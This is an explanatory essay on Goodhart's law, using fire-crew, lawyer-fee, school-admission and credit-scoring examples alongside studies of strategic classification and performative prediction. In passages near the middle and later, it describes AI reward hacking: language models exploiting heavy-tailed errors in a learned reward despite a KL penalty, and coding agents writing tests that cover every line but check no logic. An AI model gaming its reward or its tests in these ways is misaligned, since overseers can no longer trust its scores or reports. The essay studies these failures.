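A lawyer's position is more like that of a crew at a fire. He has a good deal of control over how many hours a case takes, he can charge for them, and his client can rarely tell whether they were all necessary.

Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, compared hourly fees with contingency fees, under which the lawyer receives a share of what the client wins. They used 1992 data from a range of American states, and medical malpractice claims in Florida from before and after the state limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees delayed settlement and encouraged lawyers to file weaker suits.

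Of the studies here, this one gives the most direct support for the idea that hourly pay encourages delay, but an invented example shows why it is not conclusive. Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour is considering ten more hours of negotiation. On hourly pay, he would earn $2,000 for them whatever the result. If they would raise the settlement by only $1,000, he has a reason to continue, and his client would lose $1,000. On a one-third contingency fee, he would earn only $333 for the ten hours, so he settles and spends the time on more valuable work.

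Suppose instead that ten more hours would raise the settlement by $3,000. The hours are now worth more than they cost, so the hourly lawyer works them. The lawyer on a contingency fee would receive $1,000 for time he could sell elsewhere for $2,000, so he may settle too soon. A longer time to settlement under hourly fees could therefore mean that hourly lawyers drag cases out, that contingency lawyers give up early, or both. If the weaker suits take longer to settle, hourly fees could also lengthen the average without any lawyer deliberately delaying a case.

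### Lawyers paid by the case

Lawyers paid a flat fee per case are instead tempted to rush, as a fire crew paid per fire would be. Once they have the case, more work on it earns them nothing, and finishing early leaves them time for other clients.

American governments often pay private lawyers to defend people who cannot afford their own. Economists including Agan, Freedman and Owens have compared these lawyers with those whom defendants hire privately and tried to separate the causes of the difference in results. But the two groups differ in their clients and cases as well as their pay. North Carolina made a cleaner comparison possible in 2017, when it required six counties to switch from hourly pay to a flat fee per case while others kept hourly pay. The state based the fees on the average hours for each type of case, so that lawyers could expect to earn about as much as before.

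*Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee 2021) compared the change in those six counties with the change in the others over the same period. On flat fees, lawyers reported 11% fewer hours per case, closed cases 25% sooner, and were about a third more likely to close a case on the day they first met the defendant. Defendants pleaded guilty more often, and their chance of conviction rose by 4.7 percentage points. Their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4.6 points, from roughly 13% to 17%. Lee found no significant change in which lawyers took the work, so most of the effect seems to have come from the same lawyers doing less.

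The reported hours are the least reliable of these figures. A lawyer on hourly pay has a reason to record every hour he works, and perhaps to claim some he didn't work, whereas a lawyer on a flat fee gains nothing by keeping careful records. Some of the 11% may therefore come from a change in record-keeping. Case closing dates are harder to adjust, and the court's verdicts are harder still. Because only six counties made the switch, Lee tested the results by repeatedly picking six counties at random and treating them as if they had switched. The main results held up.

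Defendants did worse when their lawyers worked fewer hours under North Carolina's flat fees, so at least some of the lost hours had been useful rather than padding. The flat fees led lawyers to do less of the work that hourly pay had encouraged, even though these lawyers often take such cases out of a sense of public service.

South Carolina may have had more padding. Lee reports that when the whole state moved to flat-fee contracts, Schwall (2018) found a 48% fall in lawyers' hours and no effect on what happened to defendants, as one would expect if lawyers on hourly pay had been spending more time than their cases needed or billing for hours they hadn't worked. However, the change was statewide, so no South Carolina counties remained on hourly pay for comparison, and other changes at the time could have affected the results.

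## Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

In Ragusa, call-outs stopped indicating real emergencies because the volunteers had a reason to invent them. But a measure can also diverge from its goal when nobody has a reason to falsify it. Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms by which measures and goals diverge, and Manheim and Garrabrant then developed the classification.

In a *regressional* failure, a principal who picks cases that score high on the measure also picks cases whose scores are too high by chance. In an *extremal* failure, the measure reaches values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In a *causal* failure, the principal's own actions disrupt the connection between the measure and the goal. An *adversarial* failure is caused by an agent with other aims. Regressional and extremal failures can happen when the principal only chooses among existing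 cases, but causal failures and most adversarial ones require someone to change the cases.

### Regressional failure

Suppose a fire chief gives each crew a score U for its year's work. The score is the crew's true quality V plus an error ε due to luck, such as easy fires or a generous inspector. The error does not depend on quality. Both are normally distributed and measured from their averages, so an average crew has V = 0.

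A high score can come from high quality, good luck or some of each, so a high-scoring crew's quality is usually less impressive than its score. To find out how much less, look for the fraction k that makes the remainder V − kU uncorrelated with the score. Write σV² and σε² for the variances of quality and error. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of V with U is σV², and the variance of U is σV² + σε². The covariance of the remainder with U is therefore σV² − k(σV² + σε²), which is zero when k = σV²/(σV² + σε²). Here, uncorrelated also means independent, because everything is built from normal variables. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, and the expected quality of a crew with score u is

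E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σε²)

If quality and luck vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a crew that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than an average crew. When quality and luck have the same distribution, this can be seen without algebra, because the two are interchangeable and each therefore accounts for half of the total on average.

This can happen even when nobody misbehaves and the crews don't know that the chief keeps scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with any inexact measure.

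If the chief gives a medal to a crew that scored 2, he should expect it to score about 1 next year, because it keeps its quality but not its luck. He could easily mistake the drop for a sign that the medal made the crew complacent or that it cheated the first time. To check, he can look at crews that scored just as high but got no medal. If luck explains the drop, their scores will fall by about as much.

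The chief should still prefer the crew with the highest score, because k is the same at every score. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the mean quality of the top tenth of crews by score is 1.24 points above the overall mean, and that of the top hundredth is 1.88 points above. But the score predicts quality less well among the chosen crews. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 among all crews, 0.38 within the top tenth and 0.30 within the top hundredth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern "benign", because the goal keeps rising while the correlation shrinks towards zero. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where tall people tend to play better, but among the tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest.

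This may not be an example of Goodhart's law. The score was already an imperfect guide before the chief used it, and each point still predicts as much quality as it did then.

### Extremal failure

An extremal failure happens when the measure reaches high values under conditions in which nobody has observed how it relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the principal has learned a simplified version of the relationship that is nearly right within the observed range, or because the relationship itself changes at some point. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

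The invented fire drills from the first section fit the simplified version. Among brigades that held between two and eight drills, each extra drill was associated with saving ten more percentage points of property. A straight line through those figures predicts that a brigade with twenty drills will save 200% of the property, which is impossible. Even crews that took every drill seriously would run out of things to learn and start arriving at fires tired.

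People often confuse extremal with regressional failure because in both, the top scorer does worse than the score suggests. But in a regressional failure, a chief who knows k can predict the shortfall, and a higher score still indicates better expected performance. An extremal failure can't be predicted from the ordinary data, and a higher score may indicate worse performance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

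Strong selection can also fail when U = V + ε holds at every value, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose a fire chief has 10,000 reports of property saved, with the true amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 roubles. A clerk mistakenly added 500,000 roubles to each of ten random reports, and the rest are accurate. If the chief picks the 300 highest reports, the true average is 96,900 roubles. It falls to 94,600 for the top 100 and 75,000 for the top 20. The top ten are all reports with the clerk's error, and their true average is 50,000, no better than that of ten reports picked at random.

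A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, which makes very large values comparatively common. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post, explains that if quality and error are both normal, a very high score usually combines a fairly large amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is so unlikely. But if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, with little contribution from quality.

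*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examine what happens as selection becomes ever stricter. An "independent" error is one that does not depend on the goal.

| Error | Goal | Expected goal under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, tail lighter than any exponential | No upper limit | Rises without limit |
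| Independent, exponential | Bounded | Rises, then levels off |
| Independent, power law | Bounded | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Independent, power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the error | Rises, and the measure becomes almost perfect |
| Tail heaviest where the goal is worst | No lower limit | Can fall without limit |

When the error follows a power law, the expected goal falls because of overshooting. An error that passes a large value exceeds that value, on average, by a fixed proportion of it. A poor case needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, so on average it overshoots by more. Among the cases that pass, the worst therefore tend to have the highest measures.

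As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top half may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the measure loses most of its value at around the top two in a hundred billion.

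Another way to limit the damage is to penalise an agent for departing from its earlier behaviour. Developers often do this when they train a language model against a learned score, measuring the departure with a quantity called the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the agent raises the probability of outcomes scoring above some very large value t to c/t, where c is any fixed number. These outcomes add at least about c to the average score, since each scores more than t. But the larger t is, the more rarely the agent has to produce them, and under a heavy tail the penalty shrinks towards zero. The agent can therefore behave almost exactly as before and get a very high average score, with no gain in the goal. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, loosening the penalty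 instead raises the goal without limit. The scores that Kwa and colleagues sampled from real scoring models looked mostly light-tailed.

"Catastrophic" in these titles means only that strong optimisation achieves no more of the goal than no optimisation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* took the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another. However heavy the error's tail, selecting by the measure can make the expected value of the goal lower than picking at random would only if the error depends on the goal.

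Such dependence is likely in practice. More ambitious plans, for example, vary more in their true value and are also harder to judge. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting for high scores fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. Crews within one standard deviation of average receive scores with an error of standard deviation 2, while all other crews receive a score equal to their quality. A crew with quality 8, and so a score of 8, would turn up less than once in a million billion crews. A crew with quality 1 reaches that score about once in 4,300 tries. Almost all the highest scores therefore go to mediocre crews. The paper gives the limit of their expected quality as 0, but it should be 1, because the highest scores go mostly to crews at the upper end of the mediocre range. With either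 limit, choosing higher and higher scores eventually gains nothing.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* classes its result as regressional, as does its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, although these failures appear only at extreme scores. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, since the relationship between measure and goal is the same everywhere. A commenter on the post objects that independent errors are implausible. The commenter points out that smiling faces usually mean happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. In that world the relationship has changed, so the failure is extremal, and theorems about independent errors don't cover it.

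### Causal failure

Sometimes a measure correlates with a goal only indirectly, and the principal breaks the correlation by acting on the measure. Manheim's example is a classroom in which students near the front get better grades. Suppose keen students choose the front seats and also study harder. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the move does not make them keener, and seats no longer predict grades because they no longer depend on keenness.

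The teacher here changes the measure directly. A principal can also act on a common cause. If a teacher trains students in test-taking, their scores on two different tests may both rise, but the scores will probably correlate less than before, because test-taking skill, which affects both, now varies less among the students. The students may still be better off. Or the principal can act on a link between the goal and the measure. Suppose a city counts letters of thanks because owners write them when a crew has saved their house. If the city starts sending an official to charm the owners, the number of letters will depend on his charm as well as on how many houses the crews save.

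A principal can use a measure that doesn't cause the goal without causal failure, as long as they only choose among existing cases and don't rearrange them. For example, a teacher can sensibly recruit a maths team from the front row, even though sitting there doesn't improve anyone's maths, because he leaves the students where they chose to sit. Some recruits will disappoint him, but that is a regressional failure.

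### Adversarial failure

In an adversarial failure, an agent whose goals differ from the principal's causes the collapse, whether or not the principal has offered the agent anything. Suppose the fire chief promotes men from the crews with the best scores, and a dispatcher who wants his nephew promoted sends the nephew's crew to the easy fires. The luck in the scores used to be random, but now it favours the nephew. Manheim and Garrabrant consider cases like this the closest to Campbell's law.

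When the principal supplies the incentive, the result is called a *cobra effect*, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In the normal form, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the principal had overlooked or treated as fixed, such as the number of emergencies in Ragusa. In the non-causal form, the agent only selects among existing cases, as Campbell's employment office staff did when they concentrated on the easiest applicants to place.

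Adversarial and causal failures can produce the same figures. A teacher who changes students' grades for his own purposes is the principal, so the failure is causal. The same act is adversarial if a headmaster judges the teacher by those grades, because the teacher is then an agent. The classroom seating example also becomes adversarial once the teacher announces that part of the grade depends on sitting near the front, since students then have a reason to move themselves.

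The adversarial kind depends most on what the agent knows about the criterion. Regression towards the average, by contrast, happens whether or not the crews know they are being scored.

### Where the firemen belong

Before there was any special pay rule, hours at a fire could indicate hard work, because a big fire takes more time and more labour. The size of the fire is a common cause of both, and staying longer doesn't make a crew fight it better. The table shows how several rules based on hours could go wrong.

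| Rule | The crew's response | Hours as a sign of hard work | Hours as a sign of damage | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal for the longest hours, given once as a surprise | None | As good as before, but partly luck | As good as before | Regressional |
| Order to stay at least four hours, on fixed pay | Obeys | Worse | Worse | Causal |
| Pay for each hour at the fire | Idles once the fire is out | Worse | Worse | Adversarial and causal |
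| Pay for each hour at the fire | Fights the fire slowly | Worse | As good as before | Adversarial and causal for hard work, none for damage |

The firemen in the story chose their own hours and knew the rule, so their case is adversarial by definition. Its mechanism is also causal, because they raised the measure without doing more of the work it stood for. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap, describing the normal cobra effect as a form of causal failure in which the agent manipulates the measure.

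The case is both causal and adversarial because the first category describes how the link between measure and goal broke, and the second describes who broke it and why. If the city treated the problem as purely causal, it might study what hours at a fire indicate, but the crew would keep delaying even if the city understood the answer. A city that saw only an adversarial problem might look for less greedy firemen and overlook its choice of measure. The measure matters because a greedy crew would serve the city well if longer stays made for better firefighting.

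Slow firefighting is harder to classify. A crew that idles after the fire is out weakens the relationship between hours and damage. But if the crew lets the building burn, hours can still predict damage perfectly, as in the first section's example of fires that last twice as long. Slow work does break the link between hours and effort, but the city's goal was quick firefighting rather than effort.

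Manheim and Garrabrant call something a Goodhart effect only if the statistical relationship between measure and goal collapses. By that definition, the most harmful behaviour in the story is just a response to a perverse incentive, not a Goodhart effect on the goal.

### Criticisms and revisions

The scheme's categories can overlap, as causal and adversarial failure do, because it defines two by statistics, one by the principal's interference and one by who is acting. For the same reason, they may not cover every case. "Adversarial" is especially broad, since it includes a dispatcher's favouritism, Sicilian arson and any other trouble caused by someone with different aims.

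Manheim later regrouped the failures into three problems. First, the correlation between measure and goal may weaken once someone selects by the measure. Second, using the measure may change the system, as when the teacher rearranges the seats or the students rush to the front. Third, the goal itself may be incoherent, as when the members of a committee want incompatible things. The firemen fall under the second problem regardless of who acted. A city that wants its firemen to look busy and its fires to be short, but has never decided which matters more, has the third problem.

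Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, instead classifies failures by the principal's mistake. The principal may be wrong about what causes what, the shape of a relationship, or how the random part behaves. Using a drug to clear the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's disease would be a mistake about causes if the plaques turn out to be only a symptom. Assuming that accident severities are light-tailed when they are heavy-tailed is a mistake about randomness. Each kind of mistake can arise because the principal was wrong from the start, because the world changed, or because the principal's own action upset a relationship that would otherwise have held. The city that pays by the hour has made a mistake of this last kind, because hours would have kept indicating hard work if it had not paid for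 them.

The two schemes differ on whether a failure requires a mistake. Mateusz holds that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships, and counts a case as a failure only if the principal would have acted differently had they known the result. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure requires no misunderstanding. If someone builds many windmills where the wind is strongest, the windmills slow the wind and make old wind measurements inaccurate, even if the builder foresaw it. Suppose a city knows that hourly pay will cause some delay, but keeps it because every other rule would be worse. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, there is still a Goodhart effect if hours become a poorer guide. For Mateusz there is no failure, because the city would not have acted differently. Both can be right about this city, because the information claim from the first section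 is true of it and the shortfall claim is false.

In the post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim accepts that regressional failure is unavoidable when someone optimises a fixed measure without constraint, but he also calls regressional and extremal failures mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. These positions are compatible. The chief can't stop lucky crews from scoring high, but he can discount a high score by half. If he suspects heavy-tailed errors, he can also stop short of the very highest scores.

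Recent papers on AI use the labels more loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes regressional failure as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum", but in the original model, with normal errors, the highest score is still the best choice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the categories to coding agents. Its regressional example is an agent pushed so hard for speed that its code becomes impossible to maintain, which Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call extremal. Its extremal example is an agent that writes tests which run every line of a program but check none of its logic. In the original scheme, that is manipulation of the measure, as is the firemen's idling once the fire is out.

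The meaning of a "strong" Goodhart's law has also varied. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top cases, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows them. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when optimisation drives the goal to its lowest possible value. Under their definition, the law is not strong when the error follows a power law and is independent of a bounded goal, because the goal only falls back to its average.

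## Whether the agent must know the criterion

Fire crews may adapt to a pay formula even if the city keeps it secret. In the story of the firemen, the Soviet crews slow down after the city announces hourly pay, which seems to show that people start adapting once a criterion is explicit. But crews may also work out a secret rule from who gets paid. Even if none do, the crews that happen to suit the rule may prosper, and others may copy them or lose their posts to them.

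### Told, inferred or selected

A crew that knows the rule can respond at once. In the earlier model of hourly pay, it stays seven hours instead of two at the first house fire after the announcement. It can also plan, taking steps that earn nothing by themselves, such as lighting a fire to be called out to it, as the police accused the squad leader in Ragusa of doing.

Suppose instead that the city doesn't tell the crews the rule and pays them in sealed envelopes. A crew that spent seven hours on a bad fire gets 7 roubles, and a crew that spent two hours gets 2. After comparing a few envelopes, the men will probably guess the rule, but they may guess wrong. If the best-paid crew happens to have the oldest engine, other crews may think the city is compensating it for hardship, and so neglect their own engines.

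People can also learn a rule from its enforcement. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors in Chile learn how inspectors made their decisions, and so evade the inspectors better.

Now suppose that nobody knows the rule and no crew ever changes its pace. One crew in ten is slow by habit and takes seven hours over a house fire, while the rest take two. Each year, the city shares out the next year's posts in proportion to the hours that each kind of crew has logged. The slow crews' share of the posts rises from 10% to 28% after a year, then to 58%, 83% and 94%. The average house fire lasts 2.5 hours at the start and 6.7 hours four years later, although every crew works exactly as it always did. Copying could have much the same effect, if new crews imitate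 the ones with the most posts without knowing why they have them. (Training an AI system by reward can also work like this, by strengthening whatever behaviour happened to score well.)

The slow crews don't know the criterion, so they aren't gaming the measure, but houses burn for just as long as if they were. A city that looks for cheats and finds none therefore can't conclude that its rule is harmless.

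But selection can only spread behaviour that already exists. If every crew took exactly two hours over a fire, assigning posts by hours spent would change nothing, whereas a crew that knew the rule could think of working more slowly.

| | Crews know the rule | Crews infer it from pay | Nobody knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When fires start to last longer | At the first fire | After the crews have compared pay | As slow crews gain posts |
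| What has to exist beforehand | Nothing | Visible differences in pay | Some slow crews |
| Invented emergencies | Possible | Possible, if the crews guess right | Only if some crew already reports them |
| After the city abolishes the rule | Crews speed up at once | Crews speed up once they notice | Crews stay slow until others replace them |

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the general argument in 1976, against using statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Such a model summarises what people did under a certain policy. Their choices depended partly on that policy, so they will choose differently under another. The model's equations then no longer hold, however well they fitted the past.

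Suppose the city collects figures from ten towns that pay their firemen salaries of between 15 and 30 roubles a month. House fires last two hours in all of them, so the city concludes that pay has no effect on how long crews stay. It then introduces a rate of 1 rouble an hour, and fires last seven hours. The figures were accurate, but none of the salaries paid crews more for staying another hour, so the city couldn't learn from them how crews would respond to hourly pay.

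The city could have predicted the delay if it had known how tedious the crews found staying, because the tedium doesn't depend on the pay rule. The earlier model predicts the delay this way. So the critique only rules out predictions that assume people will keep making the same choices under a new policy. How much this matters in a given case is an empirical question, and some policy changes are too small for anyone to respond to.

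In Lucas's argument, behaviour changes because people's beliefs about the policy change. They need some idea of how the authorities will act, though they don't need to have read the policy or to forecast it perfectly. If the city switched to hourly pay without telling anyone, the crews would still leave after two hours until they saw their pay. Selection also makes past averages misleading, but it does so by changing the mix of crews, without any individual making a new choice.

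### Answering a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and may then change his features, at a cost, before Jury judges him. Jury wants to classify people by their original features. Contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, a difference of 2, so he will change his features only if that costs less than 2.

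In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

An invented example shows how Jury should respond. Families own anything from 0 to 300 books, spread evenly, and the school wants the children of those who originally own more than 100. Books cost 0.02 each, and a family will spend anything less than 2 to get a child in, so it will buy fewer than 100 books. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, almost every family below it buys enough books to reach it, and the school wrongly admits a third of all applicants. If it publishes a cut-off of 200, only families that already own more than 100 books will buy enough to reach it, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

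It does so at the expense of the middle third of families, who all deserved a place but now have to buy an average of 50 books each. A family that started with 101 books spends 1.98 to gain 2.

Secrecy would avoid this expense if it worked. If nobody knows or guesses the cut-off of 100, no family buys a book and the school makes no mistakes. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them by watching who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people learn a rule imperfectly in this way. It gives the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, whose secret formula campaigners tried to reconstruct from scores that members of the public donated.

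In the school example, suppose the cut-off is 200 books, but the school keeps it secret and families guess 180. Families with 80 to 180 books buy enough to reach 180, and the school rejects them. Families with 180 to 200 think they are already safe, so they buy nothing and are also rejected. The guess is wrong about only this second group, 7% of families, yet the school now wrongly rejects a third of all applicants.

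| Cut-off | What families believe | Families who buy books | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, secret | Nothing | None | 0% |
| 100, published | 100 | Nearly all with fewer than 100 | 33% |
| 200, published | 200 | Those with 100 to 200 | 0% |
| 200, secret | 180 | Those with 80 to 180 | 33% |
| 200, secret | 220 | Those with 120 to 220 | 7% |

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from hiding the rule the "price of opacity". Here it is 33 percentage points if families guess 180 and about 7 if they guess 220. A small misunderstanding can do this much harm because everyone who games the rule aims just past the same cutoff. Hiding the rule can also reduce error, because wrong guesses sometimes happen to correct the rule's own mistakes. In experiments with loan-request data, however, secrecy often added a lot of error, and it did the most harm to people with few social connections,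 who had fewer examples to learn from.

Finding the best rule to publish is easy with a single cut-off and a fixed price per book. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for this and similar cases, but show that if the difficulty of changing features can follow any pattern, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding a rule that is only better than similar rules. Rough solutions may be good enough. On spam-review data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed only a little, even though it used rough estimates of how hard gaming was for them.

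### How much disclosure costs

Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect of knowing the criterion in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, much as lenders' apps in Kenya do to decide who gets credit. In some weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if a formula predicted from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the formula.

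When participants could see the formula, standard formulas predicted 23% less well on average, while formulas that gave less weight to easily faked behaviour predicted only about 8% less well. To find out what was easy to fake, the researchers had first paid people to change one behaviour at a time. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th, so a formula that doesn't account for gaming partly rewards skill at it.

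The simple formulas used in the challenges explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence scores, though they explained 62% for overall phone activity. A 23% loss may not matter when a formula explains so little to begin with. Participants who couldn't see the formula also still knew which kind of person they had to resemble, so the experiment compares seeing the formula with guessing it, rather than with knowing nothing about it.

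### Predictions that change what they predict

A rule can change people's behaviour even when they aren't trying to get a better result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers any prediction that affects the outcome it is about, with strategic classification as a special case. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default even if she doesn't know the bank has a model.

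Their mathematical example uses a biased coin, but we can recast it as loans. Suppose 30% of a group of risky borrowers would repay if the bank's forecast had no effect on them. The bank raises the interest rate for each percentage point its forecast is below 50%, and each increase lowers the share who repay by 0.2 points. A forecast of 30% is 20 points below 50%, so only 26% repay. The bank updates its forecast to 26%, and 25.2% repay. If it keeps updating, the forecast settles at 25%, where it matches the share who repay.

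Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, because the data it produces give the bank no reason to change it. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast has a smaller average error when each is measured on the data it produces. If the bank uses squared error, the optimal forecast is that about 17% of borrowers will repay, and 23% then do. This forecast is more than six points below the actual repayment rate, but it pushes the group closer to certain default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

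In general, let μ be how far the repayment rate is from one half when the forecast has no effect, and let ε be the strength of that effect. The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − ε) away from one half, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. The example uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The two forecasts are the same only if ε is zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart.

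"Optimal" here means best for the forecaster's error score. A manager who rewarded the bank's analysts for accuracy would give them a reason to ruin borrowers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly distinguishes predictions that fit the data they have shaped from predictions that are valuable.

Many organisations respond to changing behaviour by updating their rules whenever the old ones stop working. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable rule if small changes to the rule affect people's behaviour little enough and the error measure is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise the updates may never settle. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how badly repeated updating can go, the average squared error rose from 0.27 to almost 4,000 once people responded to the first rule. Two updates using all past data reduced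 it to about 8, but it took roughly a thousand updates to get within about 1% of a rule designed to account for gaming from the start. Updates that used only the latest data swung back and forth without settling.

### Announced and secret checks

A principal can also publish the rule and keep secret only where it will check for compliance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to examine whether a school should announce what its exam will cover.

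Suppose the police can patrol one of a road's ten stretches, and the fine for speeding there is 100. If they keep the location secret, a driver who speeds on any stretch has a one-in-ten chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 10 for each stretch. A driver who gains 5 from speeding on a stretch will obey the limit on all ten. If the police announce the location, he will obey the limit only there and speed on the other nine.

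A driver in more of a hurry gains 20 from speeding on each stretch, so an expected fine of 10 doesn't deter him. He speeds everywhere if the patrol is secret, but if the police announce where it is, he slows down on that stretch to avoid a certain fine of 100. The police should therefore announce the patrol to a driver like him, since one safe stretch is better than none.

When the road has both kinds of driver, announcing the patrol makes every driver obey on one stretch. If the patrol is secret, the first kind obeys on all ten stretches and the second kind on none, so secrecy gives more safe driving if more than a tenth of the drivers are of the first kind. The answer also depends on how many stretches the police can patrol. With three patrolled, the expected fine rises to 30, and secret patrols make both kinds of driver obey everywhere.

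The same reasoning applies to an exam that can test only one topic in ten. Pupils who learn easily will study everything to be safe, so the school should keep the topic secret from them. Pupils who struggle with each topic may give up if the exam could be about anything, so Lazear concludes that the school should tell them exactly what it requires. Some people defend teaching to the test by saying that knowing something is better than knowing nothing, and Lazear's argument supports them in the case of pupils who find learning hardest.

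A city that sends an inspector to one fire in ten faces the same choice of whether to announce his visits. Suppose he fines the crew 5 roubles for each unnecessary hour. If the crew in the earlier model knows which fire he will attend, it finishes that one on time and wastes five hours at each of the other nine, 45 hours in all. If it doesn't know, the expected fine of half a rouble an hour halves its delay at every fire, and it wastes 25 hours. Announcing the visits never reduces the waste in this model, because even a small expected fine makes the crew leave a little sooner. Announcements help with people like the driver in a hurry, who don't respond to a small expected fine.

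For secret patrols to slow drivers down, drivers still have to know the speed limit, the fine and roughly how likely the police are to catch them. A patrol that nobody suspects can only collect fines. Researchers who study published rules have begun to include checks too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), for example, concerns the risk of an audit.

### Deliberately vague pay

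Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if candidates for the civil service couldn't know which part of a subject the exam would cover, they would have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) apply this idea to pay in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the principal wants a balance of both. The worker finds one task easier, but the principal doesn't know which.

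Suppose a fire crew divides its time between drills and chimney inspections, and the city openly pays it 5 roubles for each unit of either. The burden of the work, measured in roubles, is half the square of the crew's total effort, where a unit of the task it likes less counts as 1.2 units. The crew will do 5 units of the task it prefers and none of the other, which pays the same but takes more effort.

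If the city knew which task a crew was neglecting, it could pay more for that task. Letting each crew choose between a contract that favours drills and one that favours inspections wouldn't solve the problem, because a crew that likes drills would pick the first and do only drills. Ederer and colleagues prove that when only the worker knows which task they prefer, no set of open contracts with fixed rates per unit can make both kinds of worker do both tasks.

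The city can instead announce that it will toss a coin at the end of the month to decide which task earns 10 roubles a unit and which earns nothing. The average rate is still 5 roubles for each. But a crew that did only drills would have an even chance of earning nothing, so a crew that dislikes risk does some of both. If its risk aversion is 0.1 on the model's scale, it does 2.17 units of its favourite task and 1.98 of the other. The total falls from 5 units to 4.15, but the chimneys get inspected.

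The city has to compensate the crew for the extra risk. The coin adds little of it because the crew has hedged against it, but measurement error adds more because the whole month's pay now depends on one figure instead of two. If the errors in the two figures are unrelated and equally large, they add twice as much variance to the crew's pay as they would if it depended on both figures equally.

Open pay is therefore better if the principal knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to hedge, or if the principal has little need for balance between the tasks. Vague pay is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task and both figures are accurate. Even a slight private preference makes a worker on open pay drop the other task, while under the coin toss it shifts the worker's effort only a little.

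The proof covers only pay at a fixed rate per unit. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated open contract could match the coin's incentives at a lower cost, but they consider such contracts too hard to describe and understand. So the case for vagueness depends partly on how complicated a pay rule workers can follow.

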